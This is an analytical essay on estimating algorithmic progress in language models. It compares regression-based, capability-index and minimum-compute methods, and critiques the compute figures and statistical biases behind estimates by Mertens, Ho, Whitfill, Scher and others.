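The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute by the study's figures, scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 of this to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the individual model. These sum to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding. Compute therefore accounts for more than the entire gain, while GPT-4.5 appears to be inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

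Below the frontier, methods matter more. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about 2.5 × 10²¹, a 50-fold reduction. Using less compute lowered the score by 1.4 log-odds, but shared progress (+0.7) and the change of developer (+0.8) offset this. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was 8,000-fold. However, Minitron's compute figure covers only about 100 billion training tokens. Nvidia made the model by shrinking and distilling a larger one, whose training compute isn't counted.

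### Newer models also use more compute

All these numbers depend on the regression correctly separating the effect of compute from that of release date, which is hard because the two rise together. Suppose there were only two models, one from 2023 trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and one from 2025 trained with 10²⁶, and the newer one's log-odds were 2.2 higher. Any values for which 2β plus the period coefficient equals 2.2 would fit the data perfectly. If β is 0.8, the period coefficient is 0.6 and methods have improved 5.6-fold. If β is 0.6, the period coefficient is 1.0 and methods have improved 46-fold. If β is 1.0, the period coefficient is 0.2 and methods have improved 1.6-fold.

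Separating the effect of compute from that of release date requires models that break the pattern of newer models using more compute, such as small models released late and large ones released early. The study includes many small models released late. In its sample, the model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. Because the regression holds period and developer fixed, β comes mostly from comparing large and small models that the same developer released at about the same time.

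Estimating β, the slope of score against compute, from a developer's small and large models works if both were trained with the same recipe. If the developer distils its small models from its large ones, the small ones score better than the recipe alone would allow, which flattens the line and makes β too low. Random errors in the compute figures have the same effect. When β is too low, the estimates of progress, developer advantage and model differences are all too high.

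Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on subsets of their sample. The first two columns of numbers below are their coefficients, and the rest are calculated with the formula above.

| Sample | β | Last-period coefficient | Shared gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
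| Smaller half of those | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Larger half of those | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 times | 12 times |

The gain among the larger models is about 30 times the gain among the smaller ones. New methods may work better at scale, or β may be too low for the larger half, which contains most of the models whose compute is a guess. With only 61 models in each half, the regression can't distinguish these explanations. The period coefficients for the second and third rows are small relative to their standard errors, so those samples are consistent with no shared progress.

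Even in the full sample, β has a standard error of 0.19, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. If the period coefficient is held fixed, the shared gain is between 4 and about 50 times, or roughly 2.3 to 11 times a year. The true range for the gain is probably wider, because if β were lower, more of the rise in scores would be attributed to the period term.

Ho and colleagues had to assume that old and new recipes have parallel lines. Mertens and colleagues test this by letting β differ between periods. They estimate β at 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last, with a standard error of 0.19 on the difference. They correctly report no statistically significant change, but the test is too weak to rule out a substantial one. If the difference of 0.16 were real, the efficiency gain would be about 1.8 times larger for each tenfold increase in compute.

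Replacing the three periods with quarters, or with a smooth trend over months, gives similar developer factors and a similar division of the variation. So does using an asymmetric version of the log-odds formula. But all these checks use the same compute figures, which are doubtful for the top models.

### Compute figures for the top models

OpenAI has never said how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. When the model was released, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its size either, and that outside estimates went as high as 4 or 5 trillion parameters. For 16 models without published figures, Mertens and colleagues relied on *Models Table*, a list kept by LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters. They estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Together, these figures imply around 150 trillion training tokens, nearly ten times as many as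 Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 seems too high for the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 30% utilisation, this gives roughly 9 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would produce only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the study's figure. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. Epoch also lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, but it inferred this from benchmark scores, so it can't be used as a check here.

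With the hardware estimate and β unchanged, compute would account for 1.6 to 2.2 of the 2.5 log-odds gained since Llama 2 70B. That is still most of the gain, but no longer more than all of it. On the study's own accounting, compute's share of GPT-4.5's score would be 73 to 79%, about the same as Llama 2 70B's 77%. The finding that the frontier is becoming more compute-driven would disappear. (Lower compute figures for the top models would also steepen the fitted line, which would give some credit back to compute.)

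Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the study's first period, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 25 times that of Llama 2 70B. The 5,000-fold increase therefore compares the best open model of 2023 with the best closed model of 2025. Over the 19 months between their releases, that is growth of about 200 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the growth of the largest training runs at 5 times a year.

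Mertens and colleagues knew the LifeArchitect figures were uncertain and repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, was then the best model in the last period, and they again found that scale contributes most. But they list DeepSeek-V3's training compute as about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what 6 × N × D gives if N includes all 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token (DeepSeek, 2024), so with 14.8 trillion training tokens the right figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times lower.

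This correction matters more than the one for GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-V3's score is 1.8 log-odds above Llama 2 70B's. With the corrected compute figure, scale accounts for about 0.5 of that, or roughly a quarter, instead of the 1.5 implied by the study's figure, and better methods and data must account for the rest. DeepSeek's low developer factor, 2.3, is probably an underestimate because of the same compute error. The study's breakdown for this pair contains another error, since its parts add up to 1.2 but the stated total is 2.5.

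The check undermines the result it was meant to confirm. Compute is clearly a strong predictor of MMLU-Pro scores across models of very different sizes, but the claim that it explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance depends on compute figures that are almost certainly too high for both of the top models. Finding the correct share would require re-estimating the regression with active parameters for every model.

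The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no data on the compute they use when answering. With them included, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The study's data end in March 2025, before the release of GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and, according to Epoch AI, very likely used less training compute.

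## Converting composite capability scores into compute-equivalents

Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks of varying difficulty into one scale. With it, we can compare a model from 2023 with one from late 2025, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmarks, and ask how much compute the difference in their scores corresponds to.

### How 38 benchmarks become one scale

In the sigmoid that Ho and colleagues fit to every score, C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness:

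score = σ(α × (C − D))

Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles both have ratings and the gap between them predicts whether the player will solve the puzzle. The formula does not include dates or compute, so Ho and colleagues did not build in the relationship they later measured.

They had 1,324 scores from 179 models. A full grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 entries, so about four fifths of it is empty. The method works because some models took both easy and hard tests. Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, the easier of which has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1:

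| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Y | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| Z | not tested | 88% | 2 |

On the easy test, capability is the log-odds of the score, which gives 0 for X and 1 for Y. Y scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1. X is one unit below that and has log-odds of −2 on the hard test, so the steepness is 2. Z has log-odds of 2 on the hard test, and dividing by the steepness puts it one unit above the difficulty, at a capability of 2. This places Z on the same scale as X, even though Z never took the easy test.

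With real data, no set of values fits every score exactly, so a program searches for the values that minimise the squared errors. Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to make sure the benchmarks overlapped enough.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the capability scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to set two values by hand. They gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should then score 50% on WinoGrande, and each additional unit of capability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.

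On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The formula fits well where there is enough data. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains 81% of the variation in scores on average. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits about as well as the sigmoid. The formula is least reliable on the newest and hardest tests, where nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think its difficulty estimates for these tests are somewhat too high.

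### From capability to compute

Ho and colleagues relate capability to compute with the equation capability = k × ln(training compute) + b. To estimate the slope k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe. After excluding distilled models, they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a line to each family and averaged the slopes, which gave k = 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore raises capability by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units.

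With k fixed, each model's efficiency offset follows by subtraction:

b = capability − 0.168 × ln(training compute)

They calculated the offset b for every model with a compute estimate and fitted a trend through the models that were the most capable when they came out. The offset rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k (0.168) converts this into a change in log compute, which is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

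The table gives the results for each family's slope, the average, and a slope fitted to all models at once. Brackets show 95% intervals, except in the average row, where they show the range across the three families.

| Slope from | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 8 times (6 to 10) |
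| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 4 times (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 30 times (20 to 40) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6 times (1 to 50) | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5 times (2.6 to 4.8) |

As in the MMLU-Pro regression, a lower slope attributes more of the rise to recipes, and it also makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. This is why using a slope a third lower than LLaMA's raises the estimate from 5 times a year to 20. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the Llama 3.1 slope is so low. As far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They trust that estimate less than the others but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

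The last column follows a different group of models, those with the highest b at each date. A small, well-trained model can set an efficiency record while scoring far below the leaders. These records should rise faster than the offset of the leading models, and they do, by a factor of about 9 a year. They are also more sensitive to bad data, because underestimating a model's compute raises its b and can create a false record.

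Leaving out distilled models requires judgement, since developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues suspect that even OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. When they included distilled models, they could add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. The average slope hardly changed, and the yearly gain was about fivefold.

The bottom row of the table uses far more data, but its k is too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes. The estimated gain of 2.7 to 3.5 times is therefore probably too low.

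One way to deal with this is to include release date in the regression, as Mertens and colleagues did for MMLU-Pro. When Ho and colleagues did this with their capability scores, their estimate rose from about 3 to about 20 times a year (interval 7 to 40). The date term in that regression is 0.37 units a year, which implies a compute slope of only about 0.12. Compute and date are as hard to separate here as in the MMLU-Pro regression, so Ho and colleagues prefer the family slopes. A rougher check based on the compute needed to reach a fixed capability also gave a central estimate near 10 times a year.

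### Splitting the frontier's growth

The same slope converts the frontier's whole yearly rise into effective compute. A rise of 0.55 units is equivalent to using e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times, more compute with an unchanged recipe. Better recipes account for a factor of 5.9, and larger training runs account for the remaining factor of about 4.5. In capability units, recipes contributed about 0.30 of the yearly 0.55 and compute about 0.25.

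The split is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, but this agreement isn't strong evidence for it. Ho and colleagues already used compute estimates for frontier models to calculate b, so subtracting b's growth from the total mostly returns the compute growth that went in. The comparison would reveal an arithmetic mistake or a mismatch between the two samples of frontier models, but not a wrong k, which would change the total and the recipe's share together and leave the compute factor almost unchanged.

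With k = 0.20 the yearly total would be about 16 times, and with k = 0.12 it would be nearly 100.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which used 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. When introducing the index, Epoch AI (2025) noted that it could compare frontier models with models trained on 100,000 times less compute.

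Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same formula as the paper but fits it with a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. The fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which a benchmark is informative.

The two fixed numbers are different as well. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the paper's scale these models stand at 1.81 and 2.65, which is 0.84 units apart, so one unit is worth about 24 ECI points. Ten times more compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 points. To turn an ECI gain into compute, divide it by 9.2 and raise 10 to the result:

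compute-equivalent = 10^(ECI gain / 9.2)

GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, which is 12.4 points below GPT-5. By this formula, the gain corresponds to about 22 times more compute, or 28 times using the paper's own scores for the two models. Since GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its training recipe must account for all of the gain, plus a little more to make up for the reduced compute.

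The same score gain can have very different compute-equivalents on different benchmarks. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4, but their steepness is 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that is a factor of around 6,000 on WeirdML and less than 30 on ARC-AGI.

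In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra's score was close to the 165 or so expected for early September from a line that Epoch AI fitted to the leading reasoning models up to June 2026. That line starts with o1-mini in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024.

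At 9.2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by 33 each year, and a gain of 15 points to multiplying it by 43. These factors are calculated from the slope in the 2025 paper, which is based on Llama models released in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI measured the gains of 14 and 15 points, but not the compute factors. The most capable Llama model in the sample scores 129, so the calculation also assumes that gaining a point requires the same proportional increase in compute at 160 as at 120.

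Epoch AI's current scores for the Llama models allow a partial check, and they give steeper slopes than the paper does. Llama 2 70B took ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and scores 15 points higher. A line through all four Llama 2 sizes rises about 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute. For Llama 3.1, which spans a factor of about 50 in compute, the rise is about 8 points. The paper's slopes for the same two families convert to about 11 and 7 points. With the newer figures, 14 points a year corresponds to about 12 times more compute on Llama 2's slope and about 56 times on Llama 3.1's. The 33-fold figure lies between them, but it is clearly too precise to quote without a range. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 104 to 121 for Llama 3.1 8B.

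Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's score can change without any new results for that model, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. GPT-4 scored 126 in the September 2026 data. The website Globaia, using an edition with more than fifty benchmarks, lists GPT-4 at 122 and the frontier at 174. A four-point shift corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute, so comparisons across generations should use scores from the same edition.

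Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, is only 6 points a year. That converts to about 4.5 times more effective compute a year, which is no faster than the largest training runs grew. Either the slope used in the conversion is probably too steep for those models, or the largest runs of the period grew more slowly than the long-run trend, because otherwise recipes would have contributed nothing at the frontier for two years.

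### Time horizons instead of capability scores

Capability scores are abstract, but they can be related to a more concrete measure, the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and that the horizon grows about 40-fold with each unit of capability. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it estimated that the horizon doubles roughly every 5 ECI points.

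Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used horizons to estimate algorithmic progress. They treat the horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A. The yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, are then related by:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%, and it plays the same role as k. They estimated γ = 0.454 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's by running METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

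Rearranging the equation, the growth rate of A equals the growth rate of the horizon divided by γ, minus the growth rate of C. METR found that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing this by a γ of 0.454 gives 2.6, so effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. Using METR's models with known compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that A grew at a rate of 1.265, or 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614, or 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

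Their γ looks lower than the 0.62 implied by Ho and colleagues (3.69 × 0.168, where 3.69 is the rise in the log horizon per unit of capability). Most of the difference comes from the choice of families. With Ho and colleagues' slopes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 alone, the same product is about 0.50. The two teams therefore roughly agree on how much those families gain from compute, even though they measure capability differently.

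The estimates of progress differ mainly because they use different growth rates for capability. Ho and colleagues' trend, estimated from 2023 onwards, corresponds to a doubling about every four months, while the seven-month doubling covers 2019 to 2025. In Whitfill's equation, the four-month rate gives about a 98-fold increase in effective compute a year. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, methods would have improved around 25-fold a year.

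Whitfill and colleagues note that their figure is close to earlier estimates based on loss, and that it includes gains from post-training, which those estimates leave out. The agreement doesn't mean much, because the interval runs from 2 to 37. They also warn that an estimate based on two families may not apply to others.

Llama 3.1 may also give a misleading slope because Meta trained every size on the same text. Larger models therefore had more parameters but no more data, while other developers probably increased both together. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the horizon levelled off for the largest models. When they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have produced the same loss, the R² of the straight-line fit rose from 0.906 to 0.949, but some levelling remained. ECI scores also level off, with Llama 3.1 gaining 10 points from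 8 to 70 billion parameters and only 3.5 from 70 to 405 billion. If the slope does fall as models grow, a figure measured on small models understates how much compute a gain at the frontier is worth.

The paper mainly forecasts what would happen if spending on compute slowed. In its model, research progress depends only on the compute available for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, it forecasts that AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast can't settle whether automated research could sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips, because Whitfill and colleagues assume it couldn't, as they acknowledge.

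### One number for many skills

The most basic objection to all these conversions is that capability isn't a single quantity. A model can be excellent at programming and mediocre at reading maps.

Some evidence suggests that a single number can capture much of a model's performance across benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. For benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category. But Epoch points out that these figures overstate the evidence for a single ability, because when a comparison includes models from both 2019 and 2025, almost any two benchmarks will rank the newer ones higher. Rankings differ most for models released close together, which are the ones people usually want to compare.

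Ho and colleagues found disagreements of this kind in their formula's prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had found the same pattern with a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component was general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

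The choice of index can change compute-equivalents enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 ECI points overall, equivalent to about 1.6 times more compute. On Epoch AI's software engineering index, Fable leads by 3 points, equivalent to about 2.1 times more compute. Astra's scores for mathematics and software differ by 6 points, or a factor of about 4.5 in compute. Epoch scales these specialised indices to match the general one, so the comparison is reasonable, although the slope used for the conversion comes from the general scores.

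The choice of tests in the index matters less for a trend over many years, because differences between skills are small compared with the growth. It is a serious problem over a single generation, because a developer that moves its effort from mathematics to coding will appear to gain or lose compute depending on which tests are in the index.

The capability scores also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. The paper's formula uses one average score per benchmark and gives each score equal weight, whether the benchmark has a hundred questions or, like MMLU, 16,000. Splitting MMLU into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would count it twice and shift the capability scores, even though the models and questions are the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and would prefer to fit individual questions, but most benchmarks don't publish results at that level.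 The Bayesian version of the index, which allows for noisier benchmarks, still starts from one score per benchmark.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they dropped random subsets 100 times and refitted everything. The frontier's yearly rise had a median of 0.54 units and fell between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the runs. With k held at 0.168, that range corresponds to 13 to 45 times more effective compute a year. The choice of benchmarks probably matters less than this range suggests, because a selection that merely stretches the whole scale also stretches k by the same factor, and the stretch cancels when growth is divided by k. A change in the spacing between the Llama models that determine k and the frontier models that determine growth would not cancel. The two groups rely on different benchmarks, because the tests that separate small Llama models are far too easy for GPT-5.

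A related worry is that developers deliberately tune models to popular tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report in their announcements with benchmarks that none of them mention. Models' capability scores were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a gap equivalent to doubling their compute. Random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps of that size fairly often, so the difference may be due to chance.

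## Tracking the least compute needed for a fixed score

Any conversion of a capability score into equivalent compute depends on the compute slope, which nobody knows well. Comparing models of equal capability avoids this problem. If two models perform equally well and the newer one used a tenth of the training compute, the efficiency gain is tenfold whatever the slope is. Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

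To estimate how fast the compute needed for a given score falls, a researcher goes through the models in order of release. The first model to reach the score starts the list. A later model joins only if it reaches the score with less compute than every model already listed. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. For example, if the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP, a second took 4 × 10²⁴ six months later, and a third took 10²⁴ after a year, the fitted line shows compute falling tenfold a year, or halving every 3.6 months. A model released in month nine with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not join the list, because the second model had already reached the score with less.

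Tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score directly measures catch-up progress. Comparing Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B does the same with only two models. Minitron 4B reached a similar MMLU-Pro score with one-fiftieth of the training compute.

### Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

The best-known recent estimate of this kind is *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which Scher wrote in December 2025 for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He used only the compute figures in Epoch AI's database that Epoch rates "confident" or "likely". He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, which was then a plain average of ten benchmarks.

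Scher drew one line for each threshold from 5 to 60 points, in steps of five. He could not draw one at 65 because the list for that threshold had only one model. The table shows the nine thresholds included in his average. Its last column gives the lowest and highest rates he found when he removed one model at a time and rebuilt the list.

| Index score reached | Length of line | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Range after removing one model |
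|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 months | 7 | 16 times | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 13 months | 3 | 70 times | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 28 months | 6 | 11 times | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 28 months | 8 | 9 times | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 12 months | 7 | 210 times | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 9 months | 5 | 17 times | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 8 months | 5 | 26 times | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 8 months | 6 | 16 times | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 7 months | 6 | 30,000 times | 3,300 to 210,000 |

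He weighted the thresholds by judgement, giving less weight to the two lowest and none to those of 50 or more, where each line had only two models. The weighted mean slope is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves every two months. The median of all twelve slopes is a factor of 16 a year, or a halving every three months.

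Much of the gap between those two figures comes from the line at 45. Dropping it and keeping the other weights lowers the mean from 57 to about 25 times a year. The three lines that span more than two years give 9 to 16 times a year, while the five that span a year or less give 16 to 30,000. Progress may have sped up in 2025, but short lines also exaggerate noise, so the long lines are probably the better guide.

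GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had surely passed the lower thresholds with less compute, but they lack either a compute estimate or an index score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3, but its compute is unknown. The line for 5 points therefore starts with a model that scores far above 5, which makes the later fall in compute look larger. The lines for 30, 35, 40 and 45 points all end on 10 September 2025, probably because one release trained with very little compute sets the endpoint of all four.

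The choice of compute data barely changes the averages but can greatly change the rate at a single score threshold. With only the "confident" estimates, the weighted mean is 47-fold a year and the median is 13-fold. At the 10-point threshold, however, the rate drops from 70-fold a year to 1.15-fold, because GPT-4's estimate is among the less certain ones excluded.

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. By his estimate, Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on most things when allowed to reason. This 11-fold drop in training compute is equivalent to a drop of about 47-fold per year. Scher chose models close to the most compute-efficient of their time, so the comparison illustrates the trend more than it tests it.

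Overall, Scher expects catch-up progress of about a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, which is lower than his headline figure. One reason is that Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of using models to reach a given benchmark score fell only by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Prices aren't training compute, and Scher treats this as a small adjustment.

### Shah's objections

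Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper with Ho and Denain, objected to the estimate in the comments on Scher's post. He first suspected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were producing the result. Many people in the field think Meta and xAI used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training recipes. Such a model is easy to match with less compute, so he thought catching up with Llama or Grok should be estimated separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

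Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x a year, and the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he still thought the change was large for removing two data points. He also noticed that the line at 25 points depended heavily on EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a tiny model whose efficiency he couldn't explain.

Shah's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the line can only go down, because a model joins the list only by using less compute than every model already on it. The method therefore can't return a rate below 1x, however little progress there has been. The rates it returns range from 1.15x to about 19,400x per year, even when the data include only confident compute estimates.

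Suppose 20 equally capable models came out over a year in which training recipes didn't improve. Their compute figures vary around a typical value by a factor of about three (one standard deviation), because developers differ in skill and the estimates contain errors. On average, the lowest of the 20 would be about 9 times below the typical value, so a line through the successive records would show fast progress even though recipes hadn't improved.

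An early version of the analysis gave an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 200 a year. Scher then found that Epoch's compute figures for two small models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, were wrong. Overestimating a model's compute usually doesn't affect the trend, because the model just isn't counted among those that set a new low, but underestimating it can make that model an endpoint of a trend line.

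Scher replied that the numbers are imprecise but nearly all high. The last column of his table partly supports him. Except at 10 points, removing any one model never brought the rate below a factor of about 8 a year, well above his earlier estimate of 3, which came from research on pretraining alone. But removing one model only tests for a single bad estimate, not for the downward bias that comes from picking record-holders among many noisy estimates.

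Shah also argued that later models have three advantages that inflate the measured rate:

- Developers tune them more heavily to popular benchmarks.
- More of the test questions have leaked into training data, though he doubted that this matters much.
- More of them have had reasoning training.

Scher accepted the first two as limitations. The index also has a related bias because it relies heavily on recent tests of tool use, which nobody was training for two years earlier. Old models do badly on those tests, so old recipes look less efficient than they were. Scher thinks this bias is tolerable if the aim is to predict how little compute someone would need to build a model that is good at today's tasks.

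Scher and Shah disagreed about how to treat reasoning training. Scher counts it as algorithmic progress, like the switch to the transformer architecture. Shah answered that researchers tracked training compute as a proxy for the cost of getting a result, and that reasoning models shift part of that cost to when they are used. Scher estimates that the newer Qwen model needed about 60 million output tokens to complete the index and cost $38 to run, against 8.5 million tokens and $3.40 for the older one. He considers such sums too small to matter for dangerous uses, but Shah thinks they matter for tasks that are only now becoming worth automating. Reasoning training doesn't fully explain the Qwen result, because the two base models, which had none, were also very close in ability.

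Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that the least compute used to reach 65 by 29 September 2026 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, 13 times less. Shah's 80% interval was narrower, from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴, while Scher's was from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah added that a forecast about benchmark scores would probably overstate real catch-up progress. Checking either prediction requires the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in it.

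### The same check on capability scores

Ho and colleagues had already applied almost the same method in an appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper. They used bands of capability 0.3 units wide, for example from 0.8 to 1.1, instead of a threshold. In each band they started with the first model that had a compute estimate and listed the later ones that set a new low for compute. They fitted a line wherever at least three models qualified.

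In the ten bands that passed, the least compute needed fell by factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400 a year, with a median of 10. The bands overlap, so they amount to far fewer than ten independent measurements. Small changes in a band's edges can also change the estimate greatly. For example, the band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives a factor of 300 a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10.

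Part of the trouble is that the bands are 0.3 units wide, which corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute on the paper's own compute slope. If the first model were near the top of a band and a later one near the bottom, the comparison would show an apparent sixfold gain even if the training recipe had not changed. Narrower bands would fix this, but they would contain too few models to fit a line.

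Ho and colleagues call the method quite unreliable for lack of data, and they trust it slightly less than their main estimate of 6 times a year. Scher finds this unconvincing because the main estimate takes its slope from just 12 models in three Llama families. The sample is small, but one developer trained each family on one recipe, so the models within a family make a much cleaner comparison than a list of record-holders from different companies.

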